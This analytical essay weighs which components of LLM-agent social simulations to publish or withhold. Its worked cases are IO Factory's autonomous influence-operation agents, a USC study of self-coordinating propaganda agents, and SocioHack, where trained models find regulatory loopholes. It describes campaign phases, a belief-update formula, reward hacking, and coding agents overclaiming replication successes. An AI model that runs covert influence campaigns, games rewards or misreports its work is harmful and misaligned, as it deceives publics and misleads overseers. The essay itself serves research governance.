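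All these benchmarks judge agents against the paper's own results or rubrics based on the paper. An attacker needs only something that works, which is easier to achieve but harder to confirm. The most common mistake in RECLAIM, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. The agents claimed 128 successes, but the auditing model confirmed only 73 in all. For the same reason, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) does not accept an agent's final message as sufficient evidence of a successful replication. An attacker who relies on an agent's word could end up rehearsing in a simulator that runs smoothly but gives wrong answers.

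The paper's published results help with this check, but they can also reveal withheld numbers. Suppose the rumour simulation paper describes the architecture and withholds Ben's and Cleo's thresholds, but reports two believers after the first step and three after the second. Only Ada posted in the first step, so whoever joined her then has a threshold of 1. The other person was not convinced by one post but was by two, so that threshold is 2. The reader now knows both numbers, though not which belongs to whom. If the paper had reported only the final count of three, both thresholds might have been 1. A full-scale simulator has more unknowns and some randomness, but a program can try thousands of settings and keep those that match the published charts.

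Simulation papers often leave out a lot by accident. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) reviewed 28 published simulations that use language models. They asked whether an independent programmer could work out how each simulator builds its main prompt and turns the model's reply into an action. On 77 per cent of the points scored, the programmer would have had to guess at least part of the answer. One person did all the scoring, so they call the figure indicative.

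Withholding only the code therefore delays reproduction, and the length of the delay depends on what else the paper discloses. An author who withholds the program but prints every prompt, rule and threshold in an appendix has withheld very little. Earlier publications can also fill gaps. AutoReproduce, one of the systems that *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) compares, searches for usable code in papers linked to the target paper by citation.

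An author can test an omission before publishing by giving a coding agent the draft without the sensitive component and asking it to rebuild the simulator. The runs in RECLAIM cost about 12 dollars each on average. If the agent succeeds, the omission protects little. Failure would be weaker evidence that the omission works, because a better agent or more attempts might succeed.

### State-update rules

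There is no reason to withhold an update rule that an author invented for a toy world, like the thresholds in the rumour example. It contains no information about real people, so nobody can use it to predict how an actual town would react. Similar rules have been in print since Granovetter's 1978 paper, and readers need the rule to check the result.

A rule can be riskier to publish if it was fitted to data. Suppose an agent's chance of believing a rumour is 0.05, plus 0.1 for each friend who posts it. If the author picked 0.1 for convenience, the number is harmless. But if the author ran a persuasion experiment and estimated 0.02 for one age group and 0.2 for another, a campaigner could learn from the rule which group to target, without running the simulator.

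Publishing a rule fitted to an experiment that is already public changes little, because it only repeats the experiment's estimates. The case for withholding is strongest when the data come from a platform or a private survey and the fitted numbers appear nowhere else. Reviewers need a fitted rule even more than an invented one, because the claim that the simulation resembles reality depends on it. The author could print the form of the rule with invented numbers, so that others can run the program, and show the fitted numbers to reviewers.

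Simulation files do not always divide neatly into these components. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings, to find out whether a model trained to score highly would discover loopholes. In each setting, one document contains both the starting values and the probabilities with which actions change them, so anyone who wanted to withhold only the probabilities would first have to split the document.

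### Phase gates

A phase gate only controls timing, so it usually reveals less than a fitted update rule. Reviewers still need to see it, because if a simulated protest turns violent at step 20 in every run, readers should know whether the agents' behaviour caused the violence or a gate opened at step 20 regardless of what they did.

A gate that reproduces a real limit should be changed before publication if the limit is not public and would help an attacker. Suppose a platform tells researchers how many complaints an account can collect before a moderator looks at it, and the simulator uses this number to start its moderation stage. An attacker could use the same number on the real platform to judge how far an account can go, so the researchers should replace it with an invented value. They should also change the logs, because if the moderator arrives after the same number of complaints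 in every run, a reader can count them.

A series of gates may also amount to a plan, because it lays out the stages of an operation and the signs that it is time to move to the next one. If the author took the stages from published investigations, they are already available to anyone. But a sequence found by running the simulator many times and keeping the most successful version is new, and it may be the most useful thing in the paper if the simulator is at all realistic.

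### Scoring parameters

The best-known warning about scoring comes from drug research. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described an experiment with software that a small company used to design medicines. Its scoring rewarded molecules likely to act on a disease and penalised those likely to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on scientific developments that might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, the team reversed the penalty, so that the same toxicity predictions now raised a molecule's score. In under six hours the software produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made any of the new molecules, so their predicted toxicity was not tested.

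Urbina and colleagues left details of their method out of the published paper but made them available during review. Ekins, one of the paper's four authors, adds in his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference had approved the text before they submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut further details.

Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is an argument from public equivalents. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, identifies the hazard as the ease with which the team redirected the software, whether or not the molecules would have been toxic. The review's point matters more for people who publish simulations, because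 almost any score can be reversed in the same way.

No omission could have hidden the reversal, which takes one sentence to describe and was the subject of the warning. At most, withholding the details protected the work of choosing and combining the predictive models. Leaving them out seems to have barely weakened the warning. Ekins lists a contact with the White House and an invitation to a workshop with the international chemical weapons watchdog, both of which followed a paper without those details. He still asks in the slides whether it should have happened at all.

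A score designed to help reduce harm can also be used to increase it. A platform might search for the moderation policy under which the fewest simulated people believe a false story. Someone else could use the same simulator to search for the story that the most people believe. Withholding whether a high or low score is better would not prevent this. The risk of publishing the score depends on whether it predicts real outcomes.

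The score's input also matters. A judge model's rubric for persuasiveness applies to ordinary text, so a campaigner could use it on real drafts, whereas a count of simulated believers can be computed only inside the simulator. Publishing the rubric would help the campaigner only if it predicted people's reactions better than asking a language model which draft is more persuasive. An author who has never compared the rubric with human responses doesn't know whether it does, and should say so.

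The exact weights in a score can matter little. SocioHack's scores add points for gains and subtract penalties for events such as a suspended account. Liu, Mou and colleagues multiplied the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and trained a model at each setting. With higher penalties, the models took longer to find their first loophole but still found roughly the same share of the known ones, so withholding the size of the penalties would have protected almost nothing. In the rumour example, by contrast, one digit decided the outcome, so an author has to test whether the exact values matter.

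### Initialisation material

The starting material of a run varies the most in risk of all the components, so an author should judge each part of it separately. An attacker learns nothing about the world from random seeds and computer-generated networks, and reviewers need them to repeat a run. Personas based on real people carry the most risk, because they can expose those people no matter how inaccurate the simulation is. Invented personas are usually harmless, and if the main result also holds with them, the author can publish them and keep the ones based on real people private.

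Communities that appear in a policy simulation also have a reason to see this material. Luo and colleagues want them to help choose the scenarios and assumptions, and to have a formal way to contest how others interpret the results. Community members may notice errors about their own lives that technical reviewers miss. This is a good reason to show a community what the simulation assumes about it, but doing so doesn't require publishing any individual's answers.

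Scenario text becomes sensitive when it describes an unfixed weakness in a real institution. One solution is to move the scenario to an invented world, and SocioHack offers some evidence on how this affects results. Liu, Mou and colleagues prepared 20 settings with planted loopholes in realistic-sounding institutions, then had a language model rewrite each as fiction with the same underlying rules. Trained models found about 52 per cent of the planted loopholes in both versions. However, repeated sampling from a model without this training found 44 per cent in the realistic settings and 61 per cent in the fictional ones. Models also refused direct requests for loopholes much more often when the setting sounded real. An author who plans to publish only a fictional version should therefore first check that the main claim holds there too.

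### Agent prompts and memory

Reviewers need to read a simulation's prompts, but publishing them can also make misuse easier. Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters and earn points when their choices match. In the original prompt, the model is an outside observer predicting a player's choice. With that prompt, 35 per cent of runs settled on the letter that agents individually tended to favour. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on that letter, and the agents reached agreement about three times as fast. They used a different model from the original study, so the numbers apply only to their version. Even so, a reviewer would need to read the prompt to know which of these two simulations a paper describes.

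Layout can matter as much as content. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which agents received the same persona as prose, bullet points or a table. Cooperation rates differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with one model, but by only about one point with another. Other details may matter less. In the letter game, changing the format or order of the agents' memories made no detectable difference, though with 20 runs per version, only a large effect would have been detected.

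The risk of publishing a prompt depends on the agent's role. Anyone could write the prompt for an ordinary member of the public who reads the news and reacts to it, so withholding it would only inconvenience reviewers. A prompt that makes several hostile agents divide up their work and answer criticism could save an attacker weeks, and it would work on real accounts with few changes. But such prompts are much safer to publish if the agents act only through fixed commands, such as "post the rumour", because the agents then never write anything that could persuade a real person.

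An agent's memory needs a separate decision because it grows during a run. It may start as a short biography and end up including notes on which messages worked, which an attacker might value more than the original prompt. Publishing the starting memory and the rule for updating it lets other researchers repeat the run, but it also lets an attacker generate new notes. Withholding the final memory is therefore useful only if some other necessary part, such as the hostile prompts, is also withheld.

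### Connectors to real platforms

A connector is software that links agents to a real platform. It logs in to accounts, posts what the agents write and collects the replies. A closed simulation doesn't need one, so reviewers rarely need it, and the safest course is not to build it. Liu, Mou and colleagues ran SocioHack entirely as a simulation and submitted none of its output to any agency, platform or market.

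A basic connector would add little risk, since many platforms publish instructions for automated posting. The danger grows if the connector manages hundreds of accounts, spaces out their posts to avoid suspicion and returns likes and shares to the agents. It would then supply the measurable feedback that, according to Schroeder and colleagues, hostile agents need in order to improve. The case for releasing a connector that can only read public posts is much stronger. Researchers need such software to compare a simulation with reality, and it can't publish anything, though the posts it collects may identify people and need protection.

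### Run logs

Complete logs help reviewers detect selective reporting. Li and Tao warn that researchers often present a few chosen transcripts as evidence of realism, which makes it easy to overlook how much the outcome varies between runs. Logs can also reveal technical failures, such as when the program fails to interpret a model's reply. Downes and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the papers they reviewed did not report how often this happened.

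Many logs are safe to publish. Salunkhe and colleagues released every graded transcript from RECLAIM after removing file paths and identifiers, and a record of an agent struggling to install software is unlikely to help anyone do harm. By contrast, Liu, Mou and colleagues released SocioHack's environments and the code for aggregate analysis but withheld individual strategies, which they feared could serve as ready-made playbooks against rules now in force.

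Liu, Mou and colleagues also describe the strategies from historical regulations as well-known artefacts whose loopholes real institutions have already closed, but 12.8 per cent of the distinct strategies in the historical settings matched no known fix. In a setting based on drug patents, some corresponded to reforms that legislators have proposed but not passed. These strategies are the reason to withhold the logs, although some of the unmatched ones may not work in practice, and Liu, Mou and colleagues say that apparent novelty needs a check for feasibility.

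However, a determined reader could produce similar logs, because the environments are public and the paper includes the reward formula, the training settings and the simulator's prompts. Training is not essential, since repeated sampling from an untrained model recovered 53.75 per cent of the historical fixes, compared with 61.25 per cent after training. Withholding the logs therefore stops a casual reader from finding a finished list, but it does much less against someone with money and time. An author who wanted to hinder that person would also have to withhold the environments whose loopholes are still open. Withholding a trick that is already widely known, such as the airline-fare strategy that Liu, Mou and colleagues print in full, serves no purpose.

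### The components side by side

The table applies the five questions to the typical case of each component. The last column gives an initial judgment and the facts that would reverse it.

| Component | Works outside the simulator? | Removes a hard step? | Equivalent public? | Can readers rebuild it? | Do reviewers need it? | Starting point, and what reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-update rules | Not if invented | Not if invented | Usually | Often, from detailed results | Yes | Release, unless fitted to unpublished data on real people |
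| Phase gates | Rarely | Rarely | Usually | Often, from the timing of events | Yes | Release, unless they copy a real detection limit or a plan found by search |
| Scoring parameters | Yes, if they rate ordinary text | Yes, if they predict real reactions | Varies | Partly | Yes | Release, unless the score predicts real harm better than public tools do |
| Initialisation material | Yes, if it describes real people or institutions | Sometimes | Rarely, for private details | Not private details | Seeds and assumptions, yes; identities, rarely | Release seeds and invented material; withhold real personas and unfixed weaknesses |
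| Agent prompts and memory | Yes | Yes, for hostile teams | Yes, for simple personas | Partly | Yes, often word for word | Release for ordinary users; withhold for hostile teams, unless they act only through fixed commands |
| Connectors to real platforms | Yes | Yes, if they run many accounts or return feedback | Yes, for simple posting | Yes, for simple posting | Rarely | Withhold, unless they can only read |
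| Run logs | Yes, by reading alone | Yes, if they contain a working trick | Varies | Yes, if the other parts are public | Yes, to detect selective reporting | Release, unless they show tricks that still work or identify people |

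## A worked case: what the IO Factory paper prints and what it leaves out

IO Factory contains a team of hostile agents that plan together, and every other component in the table above except a connector. It has no connector because its campaigns run on a simulated platform.

IO stands for information operations, organised attempts to change what a public believes. Olejnik and colleagues built the simulator because a coordinated campaign can be hard to recognise. Any single post may look like an ordinary person's opinion, and the coordination shows up only across many accounts over time. Platforms restrict access to the data that would reveal it, so researchers and journalists may see a campaign clearly only after it is over. In a simulator, they can trace a change in belief back to the posts that caused it, then rerun the campaign with one assumption changed.

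### Three kinds of actor and ten phases

Civilians are the ordinary users, and the simulator measures only their beliefs. Each has an account, a persona and a place in the follower network. Operators also have public accounts, but receive private instructions from the campaign. The manager has no account; it reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators guidance. OASIS, the open-source social network software, supplies the accounts, feeds and posts.

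Each step runs in the same order as in Concordia. The language model picks an action from a permitted list, a second call to the model writes any text the action needs, and the program checks the action against the rules of the current phase. A campaign has ten phases, and every phase except the last ends with a phase gate.

| Phase | What the operators do | What opens the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Study the simulated population without posting | Reconnaissance is complete |
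| Narrative design | Draft candidate messages with the manager, without posting | At least one message is ready |
| Infrastructure | Establish their accounts through non-campaign activity | The accounts are in place |
| Content production | Publish the first campaign posts | Enough content exists |
| Laundering | Relay or cross-reference existing campaign material | Enough relays have taken place |
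| Integration | Join civilians' conversations | The campaign has reached enough civilians |
| Amplification | Continue with every kind of public activity | A minimum time has passed |
| Absorption | Step back while civilians come across what is circulating | A minimum time has passed |
| Adaptation | Wait while the manager reviews progress and may revise its guidance | The goal is met, the manager returns to an earlier phase, or the loops run out |
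| Evaluation | Publish nothing while the program computes the results | None, as this is the last phase |

Every phase before the last also has a minimum number of steps, and a maximum can force the campaign into the next phase before the condition in the table is met. The phases come from public descriptions of influence campaigns, including descriptions by Microsoft, the Carnegie Endowment and a research centre at Georgetown University, so printing the phase names revealed very little.

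### From a post to a change of belief

IO Factory stores each civilian's beliefs as numbers between 0 and 10. Olejnik and colleagues call these numbers constructs, and an example is trust in public institutions. A post has no effect merely because it exists. A civilian first has to come across it, and the program has to record the encounter as an exposure. A judge model then rates the post for relevance, stance, confidence and persuasiveness. The program feeds these ratings into an update rule:

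Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here Δ is the change in one civilian's belief after one exposure. The values in the last column are invented for illustration, assuming the ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | How persuasive the judge finds the post | 0.6 |
| τ | How far this civilian trusts the source | 0.5 |
| u | How readily this civilian changes | 1 |
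| r | How much a repeated post still counts | 0.5 |
| λ | The rate the researchers set for this belief | 0.2 |
| d | The direction in which the post pushes | −1 |
| γ | How confident the judge is in its reading | 0.8 |

The product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.024, which lowers a civilian's trust in public institutions from 5 to 4.976. The program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 10 to 10.

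The factor r is max(ρ_min, ρⁿ), where n is the number of times the civilian has already seen the post. With invented values of 0.5 for the decay factor ρ and 0.2 for the floor ρ_min, the first viewing has a weight of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The fourth would have a weight of 0.125, so the floor of 0.2 applies instead. In the example, the civilian is seeing the post for the second time, and the first viewing would have lowered trust by 0.048.

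The printed formula is probably not the whole rule. Olejnik and colleagues mention that a post can be relevant but too weak to change anything, or that the judge's confidence in its reading can be too low. This implies that an exposure must reach minimum levels before the formula applies, but the formula has no symbols for them.

### Results on the simulator's own scale

The main experiments compare pairs of runs, each with a baseline run and an active run. Both runs have the same 10,000 civilians, platform and measuring rules, but only the active run has 1,000 operators and a manager. The outcome is the lift, which is how much further the civilians' average belief moves towards the campaign's target in the active run than in the baseline. Suppose a campaign aims to reduce trust, and trust falls from 5.0 to 4.5 in the active run and from 5.0 to 4.8 in the baseline. The lift is then 0.5 −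 0.2 = 0.3.

Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 pairs for each of two designs. In the first, a single campaign aimed to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and the lifts were 0.132 and 0.130 respectively. In the second, the campaign aimed to reduce trust in public institutions, and the lift was 0.336. All three lifts were statistically significant, so differences between random seeds are an unlikely explanation. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators tested only whether the software could handle that many agents.

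These are small changes on a scale of 0 to 10, and they were measured in simulated people. Olejnik and colleagues warn that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness", and that any claim about the real world would first need calibration against real observations.

The direction of the results was almost guaranteed. Operators publish posts that push towards the target, the judge model classifies which way they push, and the formula moves the reader the same way. The lift could still have been zero if civilians had never seen the posts or the judge had rated them irrelevant, so the experiments do show that the whole chain works at this scale, which is the paper's main claim.

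The sizes are harder to interpret, because λ is a setting and doubling it would roughly double the lift. The lift for public institutions is about two and a half times the other two. Perhaps the campaign was more effective, since civilians saw more of its material and a larger share of what they saw changed their beliefs. But λ can differ between beliefs, so the researchers may have set a higher rate for this one. Olejnik and colleagues sensibly interpret the two designs separately, and readers who lack the rates have to do the same.

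Some of the secondary measures are also less informative than they seem. By the end of the campaign against public institutions, 42.6 per cent of the measured civilian posts were about them, but there are no topic counts for the baseline runs, so civilians might have discussed institutions nearly as much without any campaign. The score for coordinated posting averaged 1.000 in both designs with no variation between runs, so it can't distinguish a well-coordinated campaign from a poorly coordinated one.

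The lead author makes stronger claims in a blog post about the project, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* (Olejnik), than the paper does. He writes that IO Factory can pursue any change in a population "that can be represented and measured", and that AI systems can now operate a whole campaign. The post makes clear that everything happened on a simulated platform, but it omits the warning about real persuasion. It also presents runs with other models as evidence that the system works across model families. The paper claims only that the software runs with them, and leaves open whether the agents would behave the same way. Anyone relying on the post alone would probably overestimate the risk of misuse.

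### What is in the paper and what is missing

The next table sorts the contents of the August 2026 paper by component.

| Component | Printed | Not printed |
|---|---|---|
| State-update rule | The formula, the form of the repetition rule, the limits of the scale | λ, ρ, ρ_min, the civilians' weights and trust in sources, the minimum levels for an update |
| Phase gates | The ten phases and the kind of condition that ends each | The minimum and maximum steps, and the thresholds for content, relays and reach |
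| Scoring parameters | The four ratings, the formula for lift, a description of one belief in words | The judge's prompt and rubric, and the full definitions of the beliefs |
| Initialisation material | The numbers of civilians and operators | The personas, the follow network, each civilian's starting beliefs, the random seeds |
| Agent prompts and memory | The model's name and the kinds of information each actor receives | The prompts for civilians, operators and manager |
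| Run logs | Averages and their variation across runs | The agents' posts, the candidate messages, the manager's guidance |
| Code | A description of the architecture | The program, or a link to it |

Olejnik and colleagues give no reason for any of these omissions. Olejnik's blog post doesn't mention releasing or withholding code either. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute where three of the team work, lists the paper as a working paper dated 11 August 2026, without a link to code or data. Working papers often change before publication, so a later version may fill some of the gaps.

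Olejnik and colleagues come closest to a statement about release under future work, where they propose to develop IO Factory "as shared research infrastructure", with common test scenarios, seeds and reporting rules. They don't say when, or whether sharing would include the operators' prompts. Their reference list includes a 2019 report on release strategies for language models, but they never cite it in the text, so its inclusion is not evidence that they withheld anything out of caution. Researchers may leave out code because it is dangerous, because it is untidy, or because they intend to publish it with a journal article, and we can't tell from the paper which reason applies here.

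The omissions also differ from those that a concern about misuse would produce. By the five questions in the previous section, the strongest case for withholding applies to the operators' prompts, the manager's guidance and the candidate messages, since they could work on real accounts. Each candidate message comes with emotional hooks, keywords and templates for posts. The rate constants and gate thresholds would be printed by default, since Olejnik and colleagues report no attempt to fit them to data on real people. The judge's prompt falls in between because nobody has yet compared the judge's ratings with human ones, a comparison that Olejnik and colleagues list as future work.

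### Whether the results reveal the missing numbers

Published results can sometimes reveal a withheld parameter, as they did for the thresholds in the rumour example. IO Factory's results look as if they might too, because Olejnik and colleagues report how many exposures the program processed and what share of them changed a belief (29.3 per cent). They call this share the update rate and use the same name for λ, but the two are different quantities, so the 29.3 per cent figure doesn't give the value of λ.

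For each belief in the first design, the program processed about 495,000 exposures among 10,000 civilians, or 49.5 per civilian. About 29.3 per cent of these exposures changed support for eating insects, or roughly 14.5 updates per civilian. A reader could then divide the lift by the number of updates to find the size of a typical update.

| Belief | Exposures per civilian | Share that changed the belief | Updates per civilian | Lift | Lift divided by updates |
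|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects | 49.5 | 29.3% | 14.5 | 0.132 | 0.009 |
| Trust in Russia | 49.5 | 33.5% | 16.6 | 0.130 | 0.008 |
| Trust in public institutions | 59.7 | 90.4% | 54.0 | 0.336 | 0.006 |

Going by the last column, updates were smallest for public institutions. But Olejnik and colleagues report a larger average update in that design than in the other, so the calculation must be wrong.

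Dividing the lift by the number of updates does not give the size of each update. The lift subtracts movement in the baseline runs, where civilians also read posts and change their beliefs, and updates in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a civilian in an active run has 10 updates of 0.02 towards the target and 6 of the same size away from it, for a net movement of 0.08. If the same civilian moves 0.03 towards the target in the baseline, the lift is 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 16 updates gives about 0.003, less than a sixth of the true size.

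How much cancelling took place is uncertain. The factor d allows updates in both directions, but Olejnik and colleagues also list content "in the wrong direction" among the things that may leave a belief unchanged. In the design on public institutions, the paper's measure of how widely civilians' beliefs differed was 3.865 in the baseline runs and 4.714 in the active runs, a large increase compared with the average movement of 0.336. Some civilians must have moved much further than others, and some may have moved the opposite way. Even without any cancelling, subtracting the baseline would invalidate the calculation.

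Even a reader who learned the true average update could not work out λ from it, because each update is a product of seven factors. Doubling λ and halving every civilian's weight u would leave each update unchanged, so no amount of published output could distinguish the two versions. The gate thresholds are also hard to recover from averages over 13 runs, since different runs may pass a gate at different steps.

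The printed aggregates do not reveal the constants, but this protects less than it seems to, because someone could build a working copy without them. They could write the formula into their own simulator, choose plausible constants, and adjust them until the lifts came out near 0.13 and 0.34. Many combinations would produce those lifts but might respond differently to a new campaign, so a rehearsal in such a copy would be unreliable. Using the original constants might be no more reliable, since they have not been calibrated on real people either.

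### The claim to support reproducible research

In the abstract, Olejnik and colleagues write that IO Factory "supports reproducible research and red-team analysis of coordinated influence" because it records the actors, objectives, constraints, exposures and measuring rules of each run. The records also include the prompts and the model's identity and settings. In his blog post, under the heading "The operation can be reconstructed", Olejnik explains that an analyst can work back from the final result to the accounts and exposures behind it.

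All this seems true for anyone who has the records. The team can trace a result to its causes and change one setting at a time, so for them IO Factory is a clear improvement on simulators that keep only a final score and a few striking transcripts. But outsiders have neither the records nor the program that produced them. Although the system was built to make research reproducible, they can't reproduce the paper's results from the version published in August 2026.

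Anyone can download OASIS and Gemma 4 31B, the language model used in the main experiments. The formula and the comparison with a baseline are clear enough for a competent programmer to rebuild something similar and test the general claim that a simulated campaign of this kind produces a positive lift, though for the reasons above that test is rather easy to pass. To check the specific claims, such as that the lift for public institutions was 0.336 or that most of the movement in the first design came during content production, the programmer would also need the constants, the thresholds, the judge's prompt and the starting population.

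The missing judge prompt may matter most. The judge's readings supply p, d and γ, and determine whether a post counts as relevant. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that these readings depend on the prompt, the definition of the belief and the version of the model. They print a fairly full description of what counts as high or low trust in public institutions but none for the other two beliefs, so a reader can't tell, for instance, whether a post praising Russian literature would raise a civilian's trust in Russia.

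### A similar study that released its code

A smaller study, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., October 2025), took the opposite course. It simulated a political influence campaign to see whether agents would coordinate without human direction. The simulation placed 10 operators among 40 ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics. The operators had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. In the first condition, they knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met in private every five steps to review their performance and propose strategies, which a separate agent then ranked.

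The conference version by Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) used ten runs per condition, up from three. When operators knew only the goal, they directed 83 per cent of their re-shares at fellow operators. The figure rose to 96 per cent when they knew their teammates, and private meetings did not raise it further. Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing who is on the team produces nearly as much coordination as planning together. A single larger run per condition, with 500 agents, showed broadly the same pattern. Orlando and colleagues warn that the simulated platform had no moderation and a higher share of operators than real campaigns have, so the results can be used to compare the three conditions but not to estimate real impact.

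The 2025 version linked to the code in an anonymous repository. The 2026 version links to a public archive that holds the code and an interactive dashboard for exploring the runs. Orlando and colleagues say they released these "to promote transparency and reproducibility". They also print the operators' prompts, with blanks for the topic, candidate and hashtag, along with settings such as the number of posts each agent sees. In their ethics statement, they argue that documenting these dynamics openly helps platforms and policymakers, and they describe the work as offering insight "rather than actionable prescriptions for real-world campaigns".

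That description is debatable, because a prompt that instructs an agent to join a covert campaign is close to a prescription. In USC Viterbi's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), team member Luca Luceri calls the threat "already technically possible". If the threat already exists, publishing working code may add little to it. The prompts are short and state a goal in ordinary language, so most people who wanted similar ones could write them. The strategies the agents proposed, such as boosting popular posts and repeating shared phrases, resemble what investigators have documented in real campaigns. The release also doesn't supply accounts that a platform will trust. The case for publishing is therefore fairly good, but the ethics statement doesn't make it or discuss how somebody might misuse the code.

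The statement is also incomplete about the personas. It says that the study relies exclusively on simulated agents and synthetic data, with no personally identifiable information. But the ordinary users' profiles come from a collection of real Twitter posts about the 2020 US election, and each of these agents' prompts includes a name and a background summary derived from that collection. The summaries may disguise their sources well, but Orlando and colleagues don't explain how, or say whether the archive includes the profiles. These questions matter more to the people behind the accounts than anything in the operators' prompts.

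Most of the study's figures changed slightly between its two versions, as the number of runs rose from three to ten. But the table on use of the hashtag has the same nine averages and nine standard deviations in both, although one caption attributes them to three runs and the other to ten. The most likely explanation is that nobody updated the table. Because the code has been released, an outsider can run the simulation and check the figures, which nobody can do for IO Factory. Each step took the team about an hour on two graphics processors, so repeating 50 steps in ten runs under three conditions would take about 1,500 hours, or two months on one such machine.

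Orlando and colleagues have already released code for agents that promote a hashtag together and learn from the response, so publishing the prompts for IO Factory's operators would give an attacker little more for that purpose. IO Factory goes further because its agents design messages to change a chosen belief, and its manager revises the campaign according to how far that belief has moved. If Olejnik and colleagues share their system, they should examine the prompts for these two functions before release.

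## What withholding costs: checking and repeating the results

A simulation's result can come from how the agents behave or from a number the author set, and the transcripts may look the same either way. Sarangi and colleagues tested whether simulated social media users are more active when an algorithm picks the posts they see than when posts appear in chronological order. Their program let each active agent take at most 12 actions per episode. Activity hardly differed between the feeds, but the agents were close to the limit under every feed, so the limit may have hidden a difference. With a limit of 20, they averaged 16.91 actions under one recommendation algorithm and 15.60 under the chronological feed, a statistically significant difference.

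An author shortening a paper would probably leave out the action limit early, giving readers of the first experiment no reason to doubt its conclusion. The second experiment has a problem too, because more than 16 actions in response to 10 posts is implausible. When Sarangi and colleagues prompted the agents to behave more realistically, the strongest prompt cut activity to about two actions, and the differences between feeds shrank or disappeared. Readers therefore need both the limit and the prompt to tell whether the algorithm or the settings produced the finding.

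### Repeating, rebuilding and testing

Researchers use "replication" for three activities. Repeating a run means starting the original program again with the same settings and seeds. If the numbers match, the author reported them correctly, but any mistake in the program will have recurred. Re-implementing the model means writing a new program from the published description. Agreement suggests that the description is complete and that no hidden error caused the result. Testing the claim means changing something that should not matter if the claim is true, such as the language model, and seeing whether the result still holds.

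Sarangi and colleagues did the last two with a published simulation of echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions like their own. On one type of network, polarisation rose by 0.584 in the original study and 0.590 in the rebuilt version. A measure of how closely agents' opinions match their neighbours' rose by 0.670 in the original and 0.579 in the rebuilt version. Results on the other types of network agreed less well, so Sarangi and colleagues call the reproduction qualitative. Echo chambers also formed on a platform modelled on Twitter. But the result did not carry over when the team replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the final match between neighbours fell from 0.411 to −0.110.

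The table gives the usual effect of withholding one component while publishing the rest.

| Withheld | Repeating a run | Re-implementing the model | Testing the claim with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Impossible | Possible if the rules, prompts and numbers are in print | Possible with a rebuilt simulator |
| Transition rules or their constants | Impossible | Readers must guess, and cannot explain a mismatch | Possible for a general claim, but not for a specific number |
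| Judge's prompt and rubric | Impossible if the judge affects events; otherwise the events repeat but the scores do not | Scores are not comparable | Possible if the author defines the outcome in words |
| Agent prompts | Impossible | Readers must guess the wording, which may decide the result | Possible if the claim should hold for any sensible wording |
| Personas and network | Impossible | Possible with a substitute population, comparing averages only | Possible, and a different population makes the test stronger |
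| Random seeds | Only averages are comparable | Little effect | Little effect |
| Logs | Possible, but readers can compare only the reported results | Little effect | Little effect |

Withholding does the least damage in the last column, and anyone can still test the claim independently with a new simulator. But if that test fails, nobody can tell whether the claim is false or the new simulator differs from the old one in the part the author withheld.

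Coding agents make re-implementation easier, but they don't fill this gap. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and methods descriptions from 48 social-science papers, but hid the code and results. The agents largely recovered the published findings, though some failures came from steps that the papers had left out. Re-implementing a simulation without its rules and starting material would probably be harder, because these agents had the original data and people had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible.

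Even a full release does not guarantee that others can repeat a run, because the company that provides the language model may withdraw it. *ODAR* (2026), a paper on dividing questions between language models, therefore specifies a second configuration that uses models anyone can download.

### One rule and two claims

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, tested how much their results depended on a single transition rule. They simulated people who talk to a companion chatbot for emotional support. Simulated users tend to volunteer everything at once, so the team built one that reveals deeper feelings only after the chatbot has shown understanding. Five gates, numbered 0 to 4, limit what the user may reveal. Gates 0 and 1 allow only surface facts, gates 2 and 3 allow feelings, and gate 4 allows deep vulnerability. Replies that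 show understanding open further gates, a lecture closes one, and a bland reply sends the user back to gate 1 from any higher gate.

The team acknowledges that neither theory nor data supports the rule about bland replies. To find out what depended on the rule, they recomputed the gates for 999 real conversations under four versions of it, leaving the text and the judge model's labels unchanged.

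The study's main endpoint measures whether users open up more to a sympathetic chatbot than to one that provokes them. Each persona talks to both. A conversation scores 1 if the user gets beyond surface facts and 0 otherwise, and the endpoint is the average difference between the two scores. If 60 of 100 personas open up only to the sympathetic chatbot and the other 40 act the same with both, the endpoint is 0.6. It uses the deepest thing the user said and ignores the state of the gates, so rescoring the same conversations under a different rule can't change it. In the replay, the average deepest layer was 1.211 on a scale from 0 to 2 under all four versions.

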